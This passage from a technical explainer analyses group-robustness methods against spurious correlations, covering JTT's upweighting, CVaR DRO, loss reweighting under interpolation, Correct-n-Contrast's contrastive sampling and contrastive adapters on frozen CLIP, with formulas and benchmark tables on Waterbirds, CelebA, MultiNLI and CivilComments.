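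On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than ERM. Equal sampling by true group reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO in the same comparison. Equal sampling draws each entailment with a negation word 44 times as often as each entailment without one, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Idrissi and colleagues offer the related explanation that the negation cue helps with only a small part of MultiNLI, so a classifier must learn other features anyway. On this account, strict balancing does more harm by losing training signal than good by removing the cue. JTT's mild upweighting factor may have protected it from this problem.

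### Which of the upweighted examples matter

Liu and colleagues changed the Waterbirds error set in several ways and retrained the second model each time. The middle columns of the table, which come from the same reconstruction as before, show how each change affects the training data, assuming the upweighting factor stays at 100. Majority errors are those that show a bird on its usual background.

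| Upweighted examples | Waterbirds among water photographs | Waterbirds among land photographs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error set | 67% | 56% | 86.7% |
| Each error swapped for a random example from its own group | 67% | 56% | 86.0% |
| Error set without waterbirds on water | 13% | 56% | 80.7% |
| Minority errors replaced by random minority examples | 61% | 42% | Slightly lower |
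| Majority errors replaced by random majority examples | 38% | 26% | Much lower |
| Random examples from the whole training set | 85% | 2% | Low |

Swapping examples within each group lowers performance by only 0.7 points, so the number of examples from each group matters much more than which photographs they are. JTT therefore needs to find enough waterbirds on land, but they don't have to be the most instructive ones.

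Removing the waterbirds on water discards useful examples and also makes the background misleading in the opposite direction, since a water background now suggests a landbird. A lower upweighting factor might have avoided some of the six-point loss. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about a related test, in which removing either the majority or the minority errors lowered worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. They had tuned the factor for the full error set and did not retune it.

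The majority replacement shows that weakening the background cue is not enough. It leaves the background nearly as uninformative as the original error set does, yet accuracy drops sharply. Most majority photographs show landbirds on land, so a random draw adds many landbirds and few waterbirds, and the share of waterbirds in the repeated data falls from 64% to 30%.

Upweighting only the true minority groups, identified from their group labels, leads to the same conclusion. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. On Waterbirds, repeating the 240 minority photographs about 19 times would make waterbirds 23% of the photographs on each background. The background would then no longer predict the label, but the classes would still be imbalanced. Upweighting the first model's errors, as JTT does, corrects for both the background correlation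 and the class imbalance, because that model also tends to misclassify the rarer class.

### CVaR DRO and the case for a fixed error set

CVaR DRO also gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong, without group labels, but it chooses them again at every step. Its name refers to the conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst-off fraction *α* of the data:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{k=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(k)}(\theta)$$

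Here ℓ₍₁₎ is the highest loss on any training example, ℓ₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on, with *αn* rounded to a whole number. The objective averages only the *αn* highest losses.

This objective has a guarantee that JTT lacks. If *α* is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss over the fraction *α* of examples with the highest loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Lowering it therefore limits the loss of every group, whatever the groups are. But the method must also guard against high loss on every other subset of that size, including collections of unrelated hard or mislabelled examples.

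In practice the guarantee helped little. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got the best results with *α* = 0.2, which covers 959 photographs, or far more than the 1.2% that show waterbirds on land. Those birds made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss examples during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points, the highest-loss examples that were upweighted included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

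On CelebA, the best *α* was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of the highest-loss examples than of JTT's error set, but there were so few highest-loss examples that they included only 13% of blond men, compared with nearly 95% for JTT. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the weight shrank as training continued.

To test whether the constant reselection was to blame, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR DRO. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, but then replaced the error set with the second model's errors every *K* epochs. They retuned all settings for each *K*.

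| Epochs between updates (*K*) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates to the error set clearly hurt. This is likely because upweighted waterbirds on land leave the error set and lose their extra weight once the second model fits them. The model can then go back to relying on the background. The set of examples that CVaR DRO upweights also fluctuates, which is consistent with this explanation.

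Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical. The table supports a weaker claim, that the error set needs to stay fixed long enough for the second model to learn from it, but perhaps not for the whole of training. Updating it every 30 epochs did no harm, and updating it every 50 scored 1.9 points above standard JTT. That lead could easily be noise, because with 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, an accuracy near 87% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone.

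### When extra weight changes a large network

The arithmetic on group shares assumes that a network responds to the proportions in its training data, but a network large enough to fit every example may not. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why using a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. If training with the usual cross-entropy loss continues long enough, the boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. Repeating an example 100 times puts all the copies at the same point, so the distances and the final boundary stay the same.

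The shape of the loss explains this. For an example well on the correct side, at margin *m*, cross-entropy is close to *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. Early in training this is a large reduction, so the example has much more influence on the classifier. But on separable data the margins keep growing without limit, and a fixed reduction of 4.6 eventually makes no difference.

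Wang and colleagues showed that the weights keep their effect under a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/*m*. With 1/*m*, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, which matters however large the margins become. They tested this kind of loss and cross-entropy on a small subset of CelebA, continuing to train after the networks classified every training image correctly. Weights improved accuracy with the slower-falling loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. When they stopped training early, weights helped with both losses.

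JTT uses cross-entropy, so it depends on stopping early or on other regularization. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, worked out what weights do before training converges. They studied a simplified network with squared loss, in which half the classes have *R* times as many examples as the other half. Without weights, the network learns to tell the common classes apart at a time proportional to 1/√*R*, and the rare classes apart at time 1. The delay between the first and last distinctions, relative to the time of the first, is

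$$\Delta T_{\text{unweighted}} = \sqrt{R} - 1 \qquad\qquad \Delta T_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1$$

The weights in the second formula are inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency. For *R* = 10, they reduce the delay from 2.16 to 0.13, and the delay stays below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) however large the imbalance. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, and the weights only change what the network has learned by a given moment. The benefit is therefore largest if training stops after the weighted network has learned the rare classes but before the unweighted one would have.

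Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same pattern in a small convolutional network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the standard loss, the network began to distinguish the two rare digits from each other only around step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The analysis supports JTT's second stage only by analogy, because it covers imbalance between classes, not between groups within a class, and describes fitting the training data, not accuracy on new data.

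Experiments on the benchmarks show that upweighting can lose its benefit when training goes on too long. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, gave the rarer class more weight, either by sampling it more often or by multiplying its loss, and trained without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed, ending no better than without the extra weight. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the rare class, such as blond men, whose photographs the model trains on again and again. Stopping at the right time appeared to prevent most of the damage, as did first drawing a less imbalanced subset, which reduces the repetition needed.

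JTT repeats individual examples far more than this. Each of the 49 misclassified waterbirds on land appears 100 times per epoch, so an unconstrained network could memorize them very quickly. The second model's settings limit this memorization. On Waterbirds, the model uses the same strong weight decay and small learning rate as the first, and Liu and colleagues keep the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

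Idrissi and colleagues measured how much methods depend on regularization by considering only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy fell by 9.9 points for JTT and 9.4 for ERM, so JTT was hardly more dependent on regularization than ordinary training. It fell by 12 points with equal sampling from the true groups, but by only 1.5 when examples were deleted until all groups were the same size. Deletion can remove the examples closest to the boundary, so unlike repeating examples, it can change even the final maximum-margin solution.

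There is also a middle case, in which a model has too few parameters to fit everything but enough for the number of parameters to matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyzed it for retraining only a network's last layer with squared loss. Let *π*₊ and *π*₋ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and *δ* the number of input features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

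$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

With unlimited data, *δ* is zero and the best weight is the class ratio, which is 4 for a rare class with 20% of the data. With one feature for every five examples (*δ* = 0.2), the best weight rises to 7. Once *δ* reaches 2*π*₊, or 0.4 in this example, no finite weight equalizes the two error rates. In tests on CelebA photographs, Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weight grew as the number of retraining examples shrank. The formula doesn't apply directly to JTT, which trains the whole network and weights errors instead of classes. But it gives a reason to tune λ_up on validation data even when the group counts are known, since the weight that balances the counts may be too small to equalize the error rates.

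## Contrasting pairs of examples: the second stage of Correct-n-Contrast

CNC changes which examples the second model learns to treat as alike, whereas JTT changes how often it trains on each example. A network such as ResNet-50 converts a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its representation, and a final linear layer predicts the class from it. When a network relies on the background, the representation of a waterbird on land is close to those of landbirds on land and far from those of other waterbirds. CNC's second stage pulls together the representations of waterbirds on different backgrounds and pushes them away from those of landbirds that share their background.

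The second stage of Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network on comparisons between examples. Each comparison has an anchor, some positives that should end up near it, and some negatives that should end up far from it. CNC has to choose all three without knowing the background of any training photograph.

### Using predictions in place of attribute labels

Zhang and colleagues train the first model with ERM and regularize it with strong weight decay or early stopping, for the same reason as in JTT. They save its prediction *ŷ* for every training example and treat it as the value of the spurious attribute. If the model has learned to classify by background, a prediction of "waterbird" indicates a water background, regardless of which bird is in the image.

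For an anchor with label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the rule is:

- Positives have the same label *y* but a different prediction.
- Negatives have a different label but the same prediction *ŷ*.

On Waterbirds, if the predictions followed the backgrounds exactly, the rule would produce these comparisons:

| Anchor | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
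| Waterbird on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
| Landbird on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
| Landbird on water | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |

The rule never compares a waterbird on water with a landbird on land. A network could separate those two by background alone, so the comparison would reward the wrong feature. (Anyone implementing CNC should follow the rule above, because a line of the appendix pseudocode in the March 2022 version prints the condition for negatives where the condition for positives belongs.)

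With two classes, CNC starts from the same information as JTT, with the same noise, since a label and a prediction together determine whether an example is an error. Most of the misclassified waterbirds in the reconstructed JTT error set are on water. If CNC used those predictions and the anchor were a waterbird on water, about three quarters of its positives would also be on water.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by clustering. They compress the first model's representations to two dimensions, divide them into as many clusters as classes, and assign a class to each cluster so that the assignments best match the training labels. Each example's cluster label then replaces the model's prediction. On Waterbirds, the clusters matched the true backgrounds more closely than the model's predictions did. All the main results use clusters.

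The inferred attribute matched the true one for 94.7% of Waterbirds examples and 84.0% of CelebA examples. If the Waterbirds figure refers to the training set, it is weak evidence that the first model inferred the background well, because the class label alone matches the background in 95.0% of the training photographs. A first model that had memorized every label would score 95.0% and leave CNC with no positives. In CelebA, the class label matches gender for only 55% of training images, so 84.0% is a large improvement over the label alone.

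### The contrastive loss on one small batch

Let *z* be the anchor's representation, rescaled to length 1, and let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the rescaled representations of its *M* positives and *N* negatives. The product *z*·*z*⁺ is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The supervised contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\exp(z \cdot z_{m'}^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z \cdot z_n^-/\tau)}$$

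The temperature *τ* is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity.

Take a waterbird on water as the anchor, with one waterbird on land as the positive, one landbird on water as the negative, and *τ* = 0.1. Suppose the network still relies on the background, so the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the other waterbird and 0.8 to the landbird. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{8}} = -\log\frac{7.4}{7.4+2981} \approx 6.0$$

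If training reverses the two similarities, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{2}} \approx 0.002$$

If the similarities were equal, the loss would be log 2, or 0.69. The loss concentrates training on the comparisons that are still wrong. Its slope with respect to the negative's similarity is about 10 in the bad case and 0.025 in the good case, so the network adjusts about 400 times as strongly to the bad case.

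With more than one positive, the loss can't fall to zero, because the denominator for each positive also includes the other positives. With 17 positives and 17 negatives, similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of 2.84, and the lowest possible value is log 17, or 2.83. The loss gets close to that value only when all 17 positives are about equally similar to the anchor, so it discourages the network from pulling only a few easy positives toward the anchor.

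### The joint objective and two-sided batches

The contrastive loss trains only the layers that produce the representation. CNC adds ordinary cross-entropy, which also trains the final layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$$

This *λ* balances the two losses and is unrelated to JTT's upweight factor. Zhang and colleagues use *λ* = 0.75. If the average cross-entropy in the small batch above were 0.5, the total loss would be 0.75 × 6.0 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 4.6.

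Each real batch contains comparisons in two directions. On Waterbirds, where *M* and *N* are both 17, a batch that starts from a waterbird contains:

1. 17 waterbirds with the prediction "waterbird", one of which is the anchor.
2. 17 waterbirds with the prediction "landbird", which are the anchor's positives.
3. 17 landbirds with the prediction "waterbird", which are its negatives.
4. 17 landbirds with the prediction "landbird".

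After comparing the anchor with its positives and negatives, the algorithm swaps roles. One of the waterbirds predicted "landbird" becomes the anchor, the 17 waterbirds predicted "waterbird" become its positives, and the 17 landbirds predicted "landbird" become its negatives. The batch loss is the two contrastive losses plus cross-entropy over all 68 photographs.

These also consist of 17 photographs from each of the four inferred groups, so the cross-entropy term is equivalent to ordinary training on data balanced by inferred group, and therefore by class. Even without the contrastive loss, this gives CNC much of the benefit that JTT gets from repeating the examples its first model misclassified.

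The second model starts from a pretrained network, with these settings:

| Dataset | *M* and *N* | Batch size | *τ* | Epochs | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 17 | 68 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| CelebA | 64 | 256 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments | 16 | 64 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

On Waterbirds, the algorithm adds up the gradients from 32 batches before each update, so each update uses 2,176 photographs, many of them repeats. The weight decay is a thousandth of what JTT's second model uses on the same data, but training lasts five epochs, which leaves less time for memorizing.

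The extra comparisons add to the training time. On a single graphics processor, the second stage took 1.8 hours for Waterbirds, 32 hours for CelebA and 38 hours for CivilComments. The first stage took between 1.5 and 3.1 hours.

### Alignment loss and mutual information

Zhang and colleagues designed CNC around a quantity they call the alignment loss. For two groups with the same class but different attribute values, let *G* and *G′* be their training examples. The alignment loss is the average distance between the representations of an example from one group and an example from the other:

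$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(g, g') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x \in G}\sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x')\rVert_2$$

Here *f*_enc is the part of the network that produces the representation. For waterbirds, the sum covers 56 × 1,057 pairs, or about 59,000. For a class with more than two groups, the value is the largest over all pairs of its groups.

For representations of length 1, distance depends only on cosine similarity. In the small batch above, raising the similarity of the two waterbirds from 0.2 to 0.8 halves the distance between them, from 1.26 to 0.63.

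The other measure is mutual information, which expresses how much a representation reveals about the attribute. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues fit a simple classifier that predicts the attribute *a* from the representation *z*, and compute

$$\hat{I}(A;Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\sum_{a} p(a \mid z)\log\frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(a)}$$

A value of zero means the classifier learns nothing about the attribute from the representation. On the Waterbirds test set, where half the photographs show each background, the maximum is log 2, or 0.69. Replacing the attribute with the class label in the formula gives *Î*(*Y*;*Z*), which should stay high.

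Both measures changed with worst-group accuracy in tests on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in five classes, each associated with one colour. As the correlation between digit and colour grew stronger, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell, its alignment loss rose, and its representations contained more information about the colour than about the digit. JTT was more accurate than ERM on the same data, and its representations contained more information about the digit and less about the colour, although JTT doesn't train for either.

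### The bound on the worst-group gap

A theorem connects the alignment loss to the gap between a class's worst group and its average. Suppose the final layer stretches distances by at most a factor *B*, the loss changes by at most *C*₁ per unit change in that layer's output, and the loss never exceeds *C*₂. Let *k* be the number of groups in class *y*, and *n*_min the number of training examples in the smallest of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every class satisfies

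$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Take two groups in the same class. The difference between their average training losses is the average, over all cross-group pairs, of the difference in loss within the pair. Both examples have the same label, so their losses differ by at most *BC*₁ times the distance between their representations. Averaging over the pairs gives *BC*₁ times the alignment loss.
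2. A group's average loss on its training examples differs from its expected loss on new data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, limits this difference to a term inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. The terms for the two groups add up to no more than the square-root term in the theorem.
3. The class average is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst group cannot exceed it by more than the largest difference between two groups.

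The square-root term is large for small groups. With *δ* = 0.05, it is 0.73*C*₂ for the 56 waterbirds on land, so the theorem allows a gap of almost three quarters of the maximum loss even with perfect alignment. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is 0.15*C*₂. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the model is chosen independently of the sample, but CNC trains its model on these examples. The theorem is therefore better read as explaining why alignment should help than as a guarantee for any benchmark.

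It also limits only the gap. A network that gave every photograph the same representation would have zero alignment loss and no gap within any class, but it couldn't distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The average loss must also be low, and the cross-entropy term and the negatives are there to reduce it.

The alignment loss in the theorem uses the true groups, but CNC aligns the inferred ones. If most of the inferred "waterbirds on land" are really on water, CNC can bring the inferred groups together while the true groups stay apart, and the theorem does not limit how far apart they stay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

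### Results against JTT and group DRO

Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The comparison uses a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training digits have the colour associated with their class.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% (20.1%) | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
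| JTT | 74.5% (90.2%) | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| CNC | 77.4% (90.9%) | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 78.5% (90.6%) | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

Averaged over the four datasets, CNC's worst-group accuracy is 3.6 points above JTT's and 0.9 points below group DRO's. CNC's strongest result is on CelebA, where it beats JTT by 7.3 points and practically matches group DRO. On Colored MNIST, its lead over JTT is about the size of the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 3.0 points for CNC and 2.4 for JTT.

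CNC's lead over JTT on Waterbirds is 4.7 points using the table's JTT result of 83.8%, but it would be 1.8 points using the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported. Their group DRO result, 91.4%, was also higher than the table's.

Both balanced batches and the contrastive loss could contribute to CNC's gain. Sagawa and colleagues sampled equally from the true groups, and CNC scores only 0.5 points higher than they did on Waterbirds but 5.5 points higher on CelebA. The experiments differ in other ways, but this suggests that balance could explain most of the Waterbirds result, while the contrastive loss adds something on CelebA.

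Worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 70.4% at *λ* = 0.2 to 74.2% at 0.4 and 77.4% at 0.8, which also suggests that the contrastive loss helps. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for *λ* = 0, which would have isolated the effect of the balanced batches.

CNC clearly fails on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy is no better than JTT's and its average accuracy falls to 81.7%, over ten points below ERM's. Labelling every comment non-toxic would be right for 88.7% of the training set. Part of the cause may be that half of each CNC batch is toxic, compared with 11% of the data. This can't be the whole cause, because JTT raises the toxic share to a little over 40% and loses only one point of average accuracy. The proxy is also a poor match, since two clusters cannot represent mentions of eight identities. The evidence is also weak, because the appendix mentions only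 a single run, although the results table gives a standard deviation for CNC on this dataset.

### Which parts of CNC matter

Zhang and colleagues tested the sampling rule by relaxing it. In one variant, negatives only had to differ in class from the anchor. In another, they only had to share the anchor's prediction. The third was standard supervised contrastive learning, which uses class alone to define both positives and negatives.

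| Sampling | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about class | Information about attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | | | |
| CNC | 88.5% | 90.9% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 93.6% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.016 |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2% | 95.6% | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Everything by class only | 62.3% | 96.8% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
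| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| CNC | 88.8% | 89.9% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 75.0% | 88.2% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Negatives by class only | 79.2% | 89.5% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everything by class only | 61.5% | 90.4% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Standard supervised contrastive learning does no better than ERM on Waterbirds. Nearly all of its comparisons are between typical waterbirds and typical landbirds, which the model can already tell apart by background. Choosing examples by class alone also removes the balance between the inferred groups, so the 26-point drop reflects both the lost balance and the less useful comparisons.

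On Waterbirds, the amount of information the representations contain about the background tracks worst-group accuracy better than the alignment loss does. Choosing negatives by prediction rather than by class gives a higher alignment loss, but also higher worst-group accuracy and representations with far less information about the background.

Zhang and colleagues tried minimizing the alignment loss directly, replacing the contrastive loss with the average distance between anchors and positives and using no negatives. This lowered the alignment loss further, from 0.60 to 0.22 on Waterbirds and from 0.30 to 0.26 on CelebA, but it also lowered average accuracy.

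The size of that fall is uncertain because the published table contains an error. It lists 82.3% average and 88.9% worst-group accuracy for this variant on Waterbirds, and 82.3% and 85.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy drops from 88.5% to 82.3% on Waterbirds and from 88.8% to 82.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy drops by 2.0 and 4.0 points. This also fits the accompanying text, which describes CNC as better on both measures.

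The mutual information helps to explain why direct alignment does worse. On Waterbirds, mutual information with the background rose from 0.002 to 0.33, even though the representations of same-class photographs were much closer together. A network can reduce distances by shrinking all its representations, which leaves the background just as easy to predict from them. The contrastive loss rescales every representation to length 1 before comparing similarities, so shrinking them doesn't lower the loss. The negatives also force the network to keep the classes apart.

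Three other design choices also mattered on Waterbirds:

| Change to CNC | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Compare anchors in one direction only | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Train the representation first, then the final layer | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Add a projection head | 82.4% | 88.7% |

A projection head is a small extra network between the representation and the contrastive loss. Contrastive methods often include one so that the representation can keep details, such as colour, that the loss would remove. CNC leaves it out because the detail it is meant to remove is the background. The effect of one-directional comparison is less certain, since its standard deviation was 3.6 points.

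When Zhang and colleagues trained the representation first, they froze it before training the final layer. Without freezing, the later cross-entropy training undid the effect of the contrastive stage, and the large gap between worst-group and average accuracy returned. Joint training avoids this because the contrastive loss is applied throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, which aligns groups without regard to class by training the network so that a second network cannot predict the inferred background from its features. It reached only 37.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the training data, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, so removing every difference between land and water photographs also removes much of the difference between landbirds and waterbirds.

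### Why MultiNLI fits the proxy poorly

The CNC paper has no result for MultiNLI, and the method does not transfer to it easily. In Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, the attribute has as many values as there are classes, and each class correlates with one value, so a prediction can indicate an attribute value. MultiNLI has three classes but only two attribute values. Contradiction correlates with negation words, while entailment and neutral both correlate with their absence.

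Suppose the anchor is an entailment that the first model classified correctly, and the positive is an entailment that it labelled neutral. CNC treats the two as differing in the spurious attribute because their predictions differ, but most likely neither contains a negation word. In Idrissi and colleagues' counts, the three labels are almost equally common among sentence pairs without negation, so for most of the data the presence or absence of negation does little to determine the prediction.

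The table uses the reconstructed JTT error sets to show how large the problem could be. It gives the probability that two examples of the same class differ in the true attribute, first for random pairs and then for pairs of a correctly classified anchor and a misclassified positive, which CNC would form if it used the predictions behind those error sets.

| Class | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by prediction |
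|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 9% | 92% |
| Waterbird | 10% | 27% |
| Contradiction | 27% | 25% |
| Neutral | 6% | 7% |
| Entailment | 4% | 5% |

The predictions make useful pairs much more common on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI they do hardly better than chance, and slightly worse than chance for contradictions. Nearly all of CNC's comparisons on MultiNLI would therefore pull together sentence pairs that differ in difficulty, not in negation. Clustering might give better groups than these predictions, but CNC's rule of one cluster per class would still produce three clusters for an attribute with two values.

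Later comparisons still lack a MultiNLI result for CNC. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) marks it as not available, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) leaves it blank. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses the same six MultiNLI groups.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for eight methods, but CNC is not among them. With BERT, JTT reached 62.5%, about the same as ERM's 62.1%. The best result, 73.9%, came from the method introduced in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). Like CNC, this method works on the representation, but it penalizes spurious directions in average representations rather than contrasting individual pairs. The worst group has only 87 examples, so an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of about five percentage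 points.

The closest contrastive method for this task is in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022). They train a deliberately weak first model and collect the examples it gets wrong with high confidence. An anchor's positives are the examples in this collection that are least similar to the anchor. Its negatives include the example from another class that the weak model represents most similarly to the anchor. Because the method uses distances, the number of classes doesn't have to match the number of attribute values.

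Lyu and colleagues then tested how easily a second classifier could detect negation-word bias from the trained network's representations. The classifier's accuracy was 85.4% when the network had ordinary training and 80.3% when it was trained with their contrastive method. Three earlier methods that adjust the loss, including one that reweights examples, raised the accuracy to between 86.7% and 89.2%. Reweighting can thus change how a network uses a cue without removing the cue from its representation, which is the main argument for contrasting examples directly. They don't report accuracy on the six MultiNLI groups, so their results don't show how well CNC would do there.

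### Contrastive adapters for frozen models

CNC retrains an entire network, which takes a lot of compute for large pretrained models and is impossible when a provider shares only the model's outputs. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) applies CNC's idea to models whose parameters stay fixed. Its main example is CLIP, which is trained on images and captions and represents both in a common space. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by checking whether the photograph's representation is closer to that of "This is a picture of a waterbird" or "This is a picture of a landbird".

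This works well on average but badly for some groups. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP reached 92.2% average and 36.6% worst-group accuracy. Training a linear classifier on its representations lowered worst-group accuracy to 7.9%.

Zhang and Ré instead train an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms CLIP's representations. It has about 263,000 parameters, 1% as many as a ResNet-50. The procedure resembles CNC's with some changes:

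1. Compute the frozen model's representation and prediction for every training example.
2. Use each misclassified example as an anchor, and correctly classified examples of the same class as positives.
3. Choose the negatives from the examples of other classes whose representations are closest to the anchor's, regardless of their predictions.
4. Train the adapter with a contrastive loss and with cross-entropy, repeating misclassified examples until they are as common as correctly classified ones.

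For Waterbirds and CelebA, they replace the frozen model's predictions with clusters, as in CNC.

| Method on frozen CLIP ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.6% (92.2%) | 74.0% (81.9%) |
| Linear classifier | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) |
| Adapter with ERM | 60.8% (96.0%) | 36.1% (94.2%) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% (89.4%) | 90.0% (90.7%) |

The contrastive adapter improved worst-group accuracy over untrained CLIP by 47 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. CNC, which retrained a full ResNet-50, reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Training an adapter for Waterbirds took about 30 minutes.

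Contrastive adapters also beat the untrained models on all nine benchmarks that Zhang and Ré tried, by 8.5 to 56 points. But on Living-17, an image task whose groups are subtypes of each class and nearly equal in size, the contrastive adapter did worse than an ERM adapter, reaching 62.0% compared with 70.7%. Zhang and Ré conclude that their method works better when the training data contain a spurious correlation. They also note that no adapter can recover information that the frozen representations lack.

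A more recent successor, *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the guess about the attribute with a few human labels. An expert labels ten training images from each group. The method averages the frozen model's representations of these images for each attribute value, and gives every other image the value whose average is closest. Its contrastive loss puts the most weight on positives that match the anchor in class and in a further label, such as the patient or bird species, but differ in the attribute. Positives that match in all three get half that weight, and those known to match only in class get a quarter.

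They report the following worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the spurious attribute is the presence of medical devices such as tubes. ISIC contains skin lesion photographs, some of which include a ruler.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.5% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Contrastive adapter | 77.7% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
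| Linear classifier with group weights | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

The weighted linear classifier uses the same estimated attribute labels as SpurCon but no contrastive loss. On CheXpert it scores two points below SpurCon, so the labels account for most of SpurCon's lead over JTT there. The contrastive loss adds more on Waterbirds (7.7 points) and ISIC (6.4 points).

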